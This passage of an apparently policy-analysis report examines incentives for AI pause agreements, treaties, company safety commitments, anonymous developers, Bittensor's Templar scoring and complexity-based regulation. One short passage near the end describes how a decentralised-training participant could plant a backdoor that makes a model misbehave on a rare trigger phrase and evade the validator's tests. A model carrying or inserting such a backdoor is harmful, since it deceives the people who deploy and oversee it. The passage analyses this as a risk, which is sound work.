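Growing computing power creates a further problem for an agreement between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper, Gan considers a leader and a follower that both pause their capability research for 36 months while continuing to work on safety. The follower is six months behind and initially makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. As it gets closer, it has fewer discoveries left to absorb, so if the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

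Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts in month 24 therefore does research four times as fast as one that starts immediately. The gap in capability is the same on both dates, but the leader has 12 months to respond to the earlier project and less than six months to respond to the later one.

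Gan models when an agreement to pause would fail. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't discover it in time, but 1 if the rival does, because the rival then starts racing too. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so *q* has to be at least about 32% to deter it.

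Monitoring detects cheating at random times, on average *m* times a month. The chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w* to deter cheating. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and the pause raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will agree to an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Worth the cost? |
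|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.0667 | No |

The two limits meet in month 18.9, when the response time is 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts at least until month 31.8. The calculation no longer applies from then on, because so little of the pause is left that the leader will restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

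These inputs are illustrative, and the dates are very sensitive to some of them. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme, cooperation ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Committing both countries to the same safety research, and checking that they do it, extends cooperation to month 25.5 because a safer pause is worth more to them. Gan also tries risk levels from the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so its threat is not credible. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety work and ends in month 10.4.

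The example also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final capability level first. If all that matters is reaching that level first, this follower gains nothing by cheating.

Countries that are more alike have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. In that case, an agreement could never start at the baseline monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. The leading American companies are probably closer to this case than to Gan's main example, so their agreements would need cheaper monitoring.

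### What changes with more than two players

RAND, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all work mainly with two players. *Racing to Ruin* extends one result to any number of players. If everyone sees every stop immediately, each firm knows that if it stops, all its rivals will see this and stop too. But this requires that no firm be the crazy type. If each rival has an independent 95% chance of being rational, a firm with one rival can be 95% sure that a stop will hold, while a firm with nine rivals can be only 63% sure.

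More players also make it tempting to stay outside an agreement. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, which no world government enforces. As Gan notes, Barrett argues that such treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country.

A variant of the earlier game with ten developers shows why that is difficult. Suppose haste gains a developer 3.5 and costs every developer, itself included, 1. If *k* developers sign a treaty to be careful, each gives up 3.5 and avoids *k* units of harm, so the treaty benefits its members only if there are at least four. With exactly four, nobody wants to leave. The remaining three would go back to being hasty, and the one who left would lose 0.5. With five, leaving gains a developer 2.5 because the other four still do better by being careful. The stable treaty therefore has four members,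 however many developers there are:

| Developers | Payoff if all are hasty | Treaty member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 10 | −6.5 | −6 | −2.5 | 40% |
| 100 | −96.5 | −96 | −92.5 | 4% |

If everybody were careful, each would get 0. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) similarly found, with more realistic payoffs, that a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

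**Assurance contracts** are meant to avoid this by binding nobody until enough developers have signed. If a contract takes effect only when all ten developers sign, a developer gives nothing up by signing while others refuse. Any developer that refuses leaves everyone with −6.5 instead of 0. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had a clause of this kind, under which it took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controls, had ratified it.

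The agreement is weak because, if nine developers sign and the tenth refuses, the nine may not carry out their threat to race. Each of them would get −1 by being careful anyway, but −6.5 by racing. If the tenth expects them to relent, it can refuse to sign and get 2.5. Grim triggers, which respond to any cheating with permanent racing, have the same weakness in large groups. Racing punishes the cheat but also hurts every loyal member, so the group may prefer to forgive.

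A punishment works better if it affects only those who refuse to join the agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that didn't join, which Barrett considers important to its success. The nearest equivalent in AI might be to refuse chips or cloud computing to developers that won't sign. That could work against companies that need huge clusters, provided the few large suppliers take part, but it would do little to stop somebody from modifying a published model.

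The numbers in the table are less discouraging if the frontier is all that matters, because a treaty among four of five leading developers achieves most of the possible gain. Fast followers would still be a problem, since they may gain ground while the treaty's members hold back.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Some companies made their safety policies depend on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. *Time* reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief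 science officer, saw little sense in one-sided commitments while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Both changes fit the theory that a company's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint. But they are weak agreements, because each company judges for itself whether the conditions apply. A rival that can't check that judgment has little reason to trust the promise, and a company that wants to go faster may use someone else's actions as an excuse. Anthropic's condition resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which waits for its rival to catch up, although in that model everybody can see who is ahead.

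OpenAI did slow down alone. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July hacking incident had forced the company to pause its model training. This is consistent with the race models, because the breach was OpenAI's own and much of the harm from carrying on would have fallen on OpenAI.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Support varied by company. By a rough count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's employees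 had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, and signatures from xAI were notably absent.

The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios called a classic prisoner's dilemma. But developers would also refuse to slow down alone in an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down if the others do. Hassabis said in January that he would be willing to pause if everyone else did, which suggests an assurance game, although he risked nothing by saying so. A statement like this can raise trust by showing employees of rival companies that they share a worry. The signers did not, however, promise to do anything once enough others had signed, as they would have in an assurance contract.

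Turning such statements into promises could also be illegal. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from colluding against their customers, and economists use the same grim trigger to explain how cartels keep prices high. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. An agreement on how fast to develop is harder to defend this way, because companies compete partly on speed. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues.

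In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for pacing frontier AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

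The plaintiffs' worry is plausible. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who think that intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established companies and their profits. But if courts treat public statements as collusion, companies lose one of the easiest ways to find out whether their rivals would cooperate. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results and report dangerous incidents to one another, but it is less clear that it could protect an agreement to delay a product.

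Involving the government can avoid some of these problems. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards the companies have to meet.

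The Accord resembles industry self-regulation with a government in the background. Askell and colleagues compare two older American examples. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's programme and impose meaningful sanctions. The comparison suggests that the Accord's effectiveness depends heavily on what the US government does when an auditor finds a serious problem.

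Audits could also help rivals learn about one another's internal models sooner, but only if someone shares the findings with them. A confidential report may make a company safer without giving its competitors any more reason to hold back. The reported deadlines cover safety teams, auditors and controls, and do not limit how fast a company may develop its models. They also do not bind Chinese developers, whose best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. If the American companies agreed to slow down, the Chinese developers would be like the outsiders in Barrett's treaties, who benefit from the members' restraint without sharing the burden.

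## What can influence developers who are anonymous or beyond a regulator's reach?

Unlike the companies that signed the White House Accord, many independent developers have no public identity, no office and little money to lose. None of the taxes, audits or treaties described so far would stop someone from downloading an open-weight model, fine-tuning it to ignore its safeguards and posting the result under a pseudonym. But such a developer still wants things from other people, including chips, an audience and money.

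### Fines that nobody can collect

A fine deters a developer only if the authorities can identify it, bring it before a court and make it pay. Suppose a shortcut is worth $100,000 to a developer that owns $300,000, and the fine is $1 million. If the authorities have a 50% chance of identifying the developer and then a 20% chance of enforcing the fine in the country where it works, the developer expects to lose 0.5 × 0.2 × $300,000 = $30,000, so it takes the shortcut. Raising the fine to $1 billion wouldn't change its decision, because it can't lose more than it owns.

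Being anonymous and being beyond a regulator's reach are different problems. An American court might struggle to collect a fine from Z.ai in China, but the company publishes its models under its own name and wants paying customers, so bad publicity can still reduce its sales. An anonymous hobbyist may live within the regulator's jurisdiction but have no reputation to protect, because they can easily adopt a new pseudonym.

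Contracts have the same weaknesses as fines. They also bind only the people who agreed to them, and someone who gets a copy of a model from a friend has made no agreement with its original developer.

Rewards look more promising because people come forward to collect them. The payer can reward people without knowing who they are or where they live, but it must know how many of them there are.

### One developer with many accounts

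Suppose a foundation pays $100 to every developer who runs a certain safety test. A developer with ten accounts can run the test once and collect $1,000. Paying out a fixed total doesn't help much. If the foundation splits $1,000 equally among the accounts of ten developers, and one of them opens nine extra accounts, that developer collects 10 of the 19 shares, or about $526. Using false identities to collect rewards or votes meant for several people is called a Sybil attack.

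Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard these attacks are to prevent unless a trusted authority certifies who is who. Strangers on a network can prove that they are two people only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on such checks:

- An attacker with eight times the resources of the weakest participant can pose as eight participants.
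- If the checks happen one after another, an attacker can reuse the same resources and create as many identities as it likes.
- If a new account needs, say, five existing accounts to vouch for it, five dishonest participants can vouch for any number of false ones.
- If honest participants run their checks at different times, even the weakest attacker can gain several identities. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers per account, it can get 20.

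The first limit matters a lot in AI because developers' resources differ widely. If every account had to prove that it controlled one H100 chip, whoever ran Colossus 1 could pose as about 300,000 developers, while a hobbyist without an H100 couldn't register. Douceur concludes that safe checks require conditions that are unrealistic in a large network, including nearly equal resources and simultaneous testing of everyone.

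An authority could check passports, but then the developers would no longer be anonymous to it. The alternative is to design rewards so that extra identities bring no gain. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, studied this problem for Bitcoin, a digital currency that pays people for computing. Suppose three developers each do four units of work and share $1,200. With one account each, they get $400 each under all of these rules:

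| How the money is divided | One developer spreads its work over four accounts | Two developers pool their work in one account |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among accounts | $800 | $600 |
| By the square root of work | $600 | $703 |
| In proportion to work | $400 | $800 |
| By the square of work | $133 | $960 |

A developer gains from using false identities if the middle column is above $400, as it is for the top two rules. Developers gain from pooling if the last column is above $800, as it is when pay depends on the square of work. Neither brings any gain under the proportional rule. Chen and colleagues proved that no other rule prevents both gains while treating all accounts alike and always paying out the whole sum, provided that people care only about their average reward. People who dislike risk would still pool if the reward were a lottery, as Bitcoin's is, but not if each received an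 exact share.

A rule that pays in proportion to work requires a unit for measuring and adding up the work, and careful development has none. A foundation could instead pay only the first person to report each distinct flaw in a model, so that someone with ten accounts would earn no more than with one. But somebody would have to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, and developers could plant flaws in their own models and then report them for payment.

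**Deposits.** False identities weaken punishments too, since a banned developer can return under another name. An organiser can require a deposit from each account and keep it if the account cheats. Because the organiser already holds the money, it doesn't have to find the developer. Like the earlier charge on haste, the deposit has to be larger if the organiser misses most of the cheating. A large deposit also keeps out honest hobbyists, and deposits have no effect on developers who don't join.

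### Services that developers still want

A developer who ignores rewards may still rent chips or publish on a popular website, and the providers of these services can attach conditions. The developer will accept a condition if complying costs less than moving elsewhere. Suppose publishing on a large hosting site is worth $50,000 to a developer, while publishing on a smaller site without conditions is worth $40,000. The large site can impose conditions that cost the developer up to $10,000. If the smaller site adopted the same conditions and the developer had nowhere else to publish, the limit would rise to $50,000.

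| Service | Possible condition | Who would enforce it | Where developers could go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute | Proof of identity, and a safety plan for large jobs | The cloud provider, with a government checking it | Foreign providers, their own chips, or several small jobs |
| Model-hosting sites | Test results, a use policy and the name of the base model | The site, by removing the model | Smaller sites and file sharing |
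| Base models | A licence that forbids dangerous uses | The original developer, in court | Models with looser licences |
| App stores | Disclosure of the model used, and a safety check | The store, by removing the app | Websites and direct downloads |
| Customers | An audit, a warranty or insurance | The buyer, by refusing to pay | Less demanding buyers |
| Public funding | Safety tests before each payment | The funder, by stopping payments | Private donors and investors |

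Casper and colleagues list customer identity checks among the non-technical ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. Cloud providers are well placed to make these checks because a few companies own most of the chips. The checks would work best for large training runs, which are hard to move. Fine-tuning an existing model takes so few chips that a provider would have to examine an enormous number of small jobs to find a dangerous one.

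App stores and customers mainly influence developers who want to make money. A hospital or bank can refuse to buy from a supplier it can't identify, so a developer who wants its business has to give up anonymity. App stores and customers have little influence over someone who publishes a model for fun, for status among hackers or out of political conviction.

The developers who would have to change the most to meet a site's conditions also have the strongest reason to leave. Those who already test their models can comply with little extra work and will stay. A site with strict conditions may therefore end up hosting models mostly from careful developers without making many developers more careful.

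Public funding avoids part of this problem because it can pay for things that developers couldn't otherwise afford. Someone who donates chips for a large training run, as Open Athena's donors did, could ask for safety tests and a staged release, and a project with no other way to get the chips would probably agree. A funder has less influence once it has paid, so it makes sense to pay in instalments. It should also pay for results it can verify rather than a fixed sum per applicant, which would again encourage people to apply under false identities.

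### What hosting sites and licences require now

The conditions on published models are currently weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a page that describes the model, but far fewer had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

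| What the 500 models had | Share |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety information in the card | 75.2% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information is probably too high, because the researchers searched for safety-related keywords, and many cards contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without saying how anyone tested it. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. This suggests most users don't choose models for their safety documentation, so developers have little commercial reason to improve it.

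Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. It would state which models and data a model comes from, how its developer trained it to behave, and how it performed in tests that tried to make it misbehave. A hosting site could require a card for every upload, but developers could lie on it. Unlike most other enforcers, the site holds the weights, so it could run its own tests without trusting or identifying the developer. Testing every upload would be expensive, but testing the 500 most popular models seems manageable.

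Use policies are harder to enforce. American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that sit behind a link and that users never clearly accepted. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 also let people use a model for almost anything, which conflicts with a separate list of forbidden uses. For example, most of Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, use the Apache licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Permissive licences also rely on copyright, and it isn't clear that copyright protects model weights.

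Chae and colleagues want licences designed for open-weight models, with the use policy built in. Such licences would help against companies with lawyers and assets, and would give hosting sites a clear reason to remove versions that break the rules. They would do little about a pseudonymous developer, because the original developer still couldn't see what that person was doing or know whom to sue. Anyone who disliked the terms could also build on one of the many models with permissive licences.

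**Filtering a base model's training data** influences even developers whom nobody can identify, because it changes the model they start with. The base model's makers can remove documents about dangerous subjects before training. According to Casper and colleagues, several studies found that this substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. One filtering method took less than 1% of the compute needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

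Filtering training data seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for cyber security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Someone with enough data and compute can also put the missing knowledge back, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. Filtering is also less useful if a comparable base model is unfiltered, because people who want the dangerous knowledge will start from that one.

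### How Bittensor pays strangers

Some networks already pay people they can't identify to work on AI. The best known is Bittensor, which pays in a digital currency called TAO and records payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers can check. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) describes Bittensor's rules as of March 2026. Maymin co-owns a project on the network, so he has a stake in its success.

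Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as generating text or training a model. A subnet has up to 256 participants. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. The money reaches them in several steps:

1. The network creates half a TAO every 12 seconds. At the price in March 2026, that came to about $1.2 million a day.
2. It divides the new TAO among the subnets according to how much TAO investors have recently moved into each one.
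3. Validators in each subnet test the miners' work and submit scores.
4. The network combines these scores. It gives more weight to validators with more stake, meaning TAO that they or their backers have committed to the subnet.
5. Miners get 41% of the subnet's payment, divided according to their scores. Validators get another 41%, and those who agree with the consensus earn more. The subnet's owner gets 18%.

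The network combines the scores by finding their stake-weighted median and reducing scores that are far above it. Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.3, so the network reduces the 0.9 to 0.3, and the miner's average score falls from 0.41 to 0.26. If the third validator held 60% of the stake, its 0.9 would be the median and would not be reduced.

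Weighting validators' influence by stake defends against false identities. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) proves that if anyone can create unlimited validators at no cost, a training network can't guarantee both that honest participants agree on one record and that the record keeps growing. Under stake weighting, a validator gains no influence by dividing its stake among ten accounts, but the rich have more influence than the poor.

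The quality of the AI does not directly determine which subnets get money or how much miners' pay is worth. Investors choose the subnets, and they may be guessing what other investors will buy. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, miners receive a fixed number of their subnet's own tokens, so the value of their pay depends on the token's price. Maymin found that the tokens of small subnets gained about 1% a day more than those of large ones. This is probably because the same payment moves the price more in a small market. Consistent with this explanation, the difference fell by about half after the network halved its payments in December 2025.

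### How Templar scores an update

Templar is the Bittensor subnet that trained Covenant-72B. Its miners each train a copy of the model and send in updates, which raises an obvious question of how to tell a useful update from a worthless one. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the scoring system, called Gauntlet:

1. Each miner gets its own portion of the training data and has to upload an update within a short period.
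2. A validator makes some cheap checks. It looks for updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format, and for miners whose copy of the model is out of date. Each failure reduces the miner's reliability factor by a quarter.
3. For a few miners in each round, the validator measures the model's error on random data, applies a small version of the miner's update and measures the error again. A larger fall in error means a better update.
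4. The validator repeats this on the data assigned to the miner. An honest update should help more with that data than with random data. If it doesn't, the miner may have copied somebody else's update, and its reliability factor drifts towards zero.
5. Single measurements are noisy, so the validator ranks the miners against one another and keeps a running rating of each, much as chess players have ratings.
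6. It multiplies the rating by the reliability factor, subtracts the lowest score in the group and squares the result. Miners are paid in proportion to these squares.

Gauntlet punishes bad work by withholding future pay. Five failed checks in a row cut a miner's reliability factor to 24% of what it was. A miner can abandon a damaged account, but a new one starts with a factor of zero and has to build it up, so even an anonymous miner has a reason to protect its reputation.

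Lidin and colleagues chose to square scores to discourage false identities, so that somebody with ten chips would run one strong account instead of ten weak ones. Whether this works depends on how quickly the score rises with computing power. If the score is proportional to computing power, ten small accounts together earn roughly a tenth as much as one large account. If it rises only with the square root, they earn about the same, and if it rises more slowly than that, the ten small accounts earn more. In a simulation, a miner that processed twice as much data got a clearly higher rating, but this doesn't show how fast the score rises in general. As the earlier table shows, squaring can also encourage miners to pool their work, which leaves the network with fewer and larger participants.

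The first public run, of a model with 1.2 billion weights, suggests that the payments motivated people. During the first half of the run, the model learned faster than one trained conventionally with the default amount of data, probably because miners processed extra data or tuned their settings to earn more.

In the much larger Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates. The researchers call 70 a minimum because accounts can change hands. But the true number could be lower if one party ran several accounts.

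Other organisers avoid the problem by choosing their participants. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Psyche Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, accepted only approved contributors. An organiser who knows the contributors can exclude a bad one permanently, and a regulator can ask for a list of them. But strangers can't join without approval, and INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 groups of machines at once. Covenant-72B did much better than both models on most tests, but it used more compute and different training methods, so its results are weak evidence of which way of admitting people is better.

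### Getting paid without doing the work

Validators, like miners, can cheat. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that some copy other validators' published scores instead of testing the miners. Because the network pays validators for agreeing with the consensus, a copier who submits the average of everyone's scores can appear to evaluate miners very well. Bittensor's *Weight Copying* adds that copiers often earn more than honest validators while spending much less. If many validators copy, few are checking the miners' work, and one validator's mistake can spread to the others.

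The remedy is for validators to submit new scores in sealed form and reveal them later, so a copier has only old scores to copy. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation that supports the network, finds that this can make copying unprofitable under the right conditions. One condition is presumably that the miners' relative performance changes during the delay, because if the same miners are always best, old scores are nearly as good as new ones.

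### Who earns the money and who is in charge

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined nearly two years of records from 64 subnets and 121,567 wallets, the accounts that hold TAO. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and the top 1% of earners received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, enough to control the scores.

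Lui and Sun also measured how closely rewards followed stake and performance. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

| Correlation with rewards | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance | about 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

A miner's stake therefore predicted its pay better than its performance did. These results call for caution because "performance" here means how far validators trusted a miner or agreed with one another, which isn't an independent test of quality. Also, one person can own many wallets, and one wallet can hold stake for many people. Both authors work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it divides money among subnets.

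Lui and Sun suggest tying pay more closely to performance and capping how much stake counts for each wallet. The cap has the same flaw as a reward per participant, because a rich holder can divide its stake among several wallets.

Control of the network itself is even more concentrated. Blockworks reports that any two of three key holders, all employees of the Opentensor Foundation, can pause or change the blockchain without anyone else's vote. The foundation hasn't published their names. Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves has set out a plan to decentralise control fully by about December 2027.

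Replacing the key holders with a vote of token owners might not spread power very far. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 blockchain organisations whose token owners can vote. In 32 of the 36 that required registration, owners had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens.

This concentration led to a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling the network in practice and of suspending payments to its subnets. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours.

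If Dare is right, somebody could also suspend payments to a subnet that was training a dangerous model. A regulator might then need to persuade only a few people to influence thousands of anonymous miners. But those people could use the same power against a commercial rival. Miners can also leave, and Covenant AI said it would continue its decentralised training elsewhere.

### Could a network pay for safety?

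Templar can pay miners without knowing who they are or why they take part, because it has a good measure of their work. The validator chooses the test data, measuring the error takes little compute, and the easiest way for miners to reduce the error is usually to do the training.

The same measure captures almost nothing about safety. A miner could send an update that reduces the model's error but also makes it misbehave when a prompt contains a rare phrase. If the tests didn't include that phrase, the miner would get full pay. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can miss malicious behaviour, and that a single bad update can do damage before the miner's score falls. Casper and colleagues note that when many people modify a model in turn, one of them can more easily insert such a backdoor, and it is harder to work out who is responsible.

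A network could add a safety score, for example by paying for updates that make the model refuse more harmful requests. But a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the network would also have to test whether it still answered harmless questions. Miners would learn what the tests look like and train for them. Even a real improvement might not last, because anyone who downloads the finished weights can remove it.

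Opentensor's paper suggests using peer prediction where nobody can measure quality directly. Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, peer prediction judges people's answers by comparing them with other people's. Someone with enough false identities can manipulate such methods by supplying the answers that their own are compared with. The methods are safer among experts whose identities the organiser knows.

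Safety work is easier to pay for when a validator can repeat it. A validator can test whether an attack gets past a particular model's safeguards, or whether a software patch stops a known attack. A network could therefore pay strangers to find such attacks or write such patches. It would need to recognise small variations on an attack it had already paid for, so that nobody could pass off one discovery as several, and to keep working attacks secret until somebody had fixed the flaw. It would also need a funder who wanted the work done, because investors looking for a profit have no particular reason to put their money there.

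Paying developers for restraint is much harder than paying them for work, because a validator can test an update that a miner has sent in but can't verify that an anonymous developer has decided not to release a dangerous model. If a network offered money for that decision, anyone could claim to have made it and repeat the claim from every account they own.

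## What does complexity theory contribute to the design of incentives?

Every incentive scheme relies on a prediction of how developers will respond. "Complexity theory" can mean the study of complex systems or the study of computational difficulty, and both fields help explain why such predictions fail.

### Feedback, thresholds and cascades

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI and its surroundings behave like other complex systems, such as cities, insect colonies and financial markets. Following the economist Herbert Simon, they define a complex system as one with many parts that interact in complicated ways, so that even someone who understands every part can't easily work out what the whole will do.

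Feedback means that a system's output becomes one of its inputs, which can make small effects grow. If a language model with a slight bias against consumers writes legal documents, later models may train on those documents and become more biased. Popularity can also grow through feedback. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* describes how, as more developers adopt the open-weight Qwen models, more adapted versions appear and attract more users.

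A threshold is a point at which a small change has a large effect. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers scale up its training, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, which Kolt and colleagues compare to water freezing.

Developers' behaviour can have thresholds too. Suppose ten developers run a costly safety test, and each will drop it once enough others have. The first drops it straight away, the second once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up dropping it. But if the second developer instead waits until two others have dropped the test, only the first drops it, because nobody else's condition is met. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chain reactions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

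A payment that kept the most impatient developer testing would preserve ten tests in the original industry but only one in the altered industry, although the two industries look almost the same on average. OpenAI's safety policy likewise depends partly on what its rivals release.

In a cascade, one failure causes others. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that takes down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures in total, including the first. That is 2 in a loosely connected system where *R* is 0.5, and 10 in a tightly connected one where *R* is 0.9. Cutting *R* by 0.1 prevents an average of a third of a failure in the first system and five failures in the second. If *R* is above 1, one failure can spread through most of the network.

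A developer who connects an AI agent to a payment system or a water plant adds much more risk if the surrounding systems are already closely linked. A charge for making such connections should therefore depend on what else is connected, as well as on how reliable the agent is.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues propose three principles for regulating AI as a complex system. One is that governments should be able to act early and on a large scale. Closing borders does much more good before a disease has spread than after, even though officials know less about the disease early on. Human inspectors may be too slow to check a tool that thousands of firms use, so regulators may need automated checks despite their flaws.

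They also want regulators to accept weaker evidence when a harm could spread quickly. For example, a regulator might tighten a standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the full study. They reason that the harm from delay often multiplies, whereas an early precaution usually has drawbacks that only add up.

Suppose a regulator suspects a flaw in a popular AI agent. If the flaw is real, it already affects 100 companies and costs each one $10,000. A recall would stop the damage but cost $1 million, and a full investigation would take five weeks.

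| How the flaw spreads | Companies affected after five weeks | Extra harm from waiting | An immediate recall pays if the chance of a real flaw is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every week | 3,200 | $31 million | 3% |
| Reaches 100 more companies every week | 600 | $5 million | 17% |

A 10% suspicion therefore justifies a recall in one case and an investigation in the other. This is a stronger argument for precaution than a general preference for safety, but the same reasoning can also weigh against a recall. If the agent's benefits also multiply because other companies build products on it, an unnecessary recall costs more than $1 million, and the regulator should demand better evidence before ordering one.

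The remaining principle is that rules should adapt. Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", since the worst effects of a complex system may be neither. They also compared four frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All four can change, but none specifies what information should trigger a change. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency.

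Regulation that changes as circumstances change can weaken developers' incentives. If a regulator raises the standard whenever a developer shows that it can do better, developers have a reason to hide how cheaply they could improve. A developer will also hesitate to spend money on meeting a rule that might soon disappear. For example, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025, about 15 months after it was issued. Regulators could reduce both problems by announcing in advance what would make them change a rule, though they would lose some flexibility.

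Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, warns that firms adapt to regulation by reorganising their work to stay below its thresholds, and that risks move from visible companies to obscure ones. A developer might, for example, split a training run among several cloud providers to avoid a FLOP threshold.

### Many models with one ancestor

A flaw in a base model can reach every model that developers make from it. The number of models that would fail together depends on how many have the same base model, and a large proportion of adapted models now descend from Qwen.

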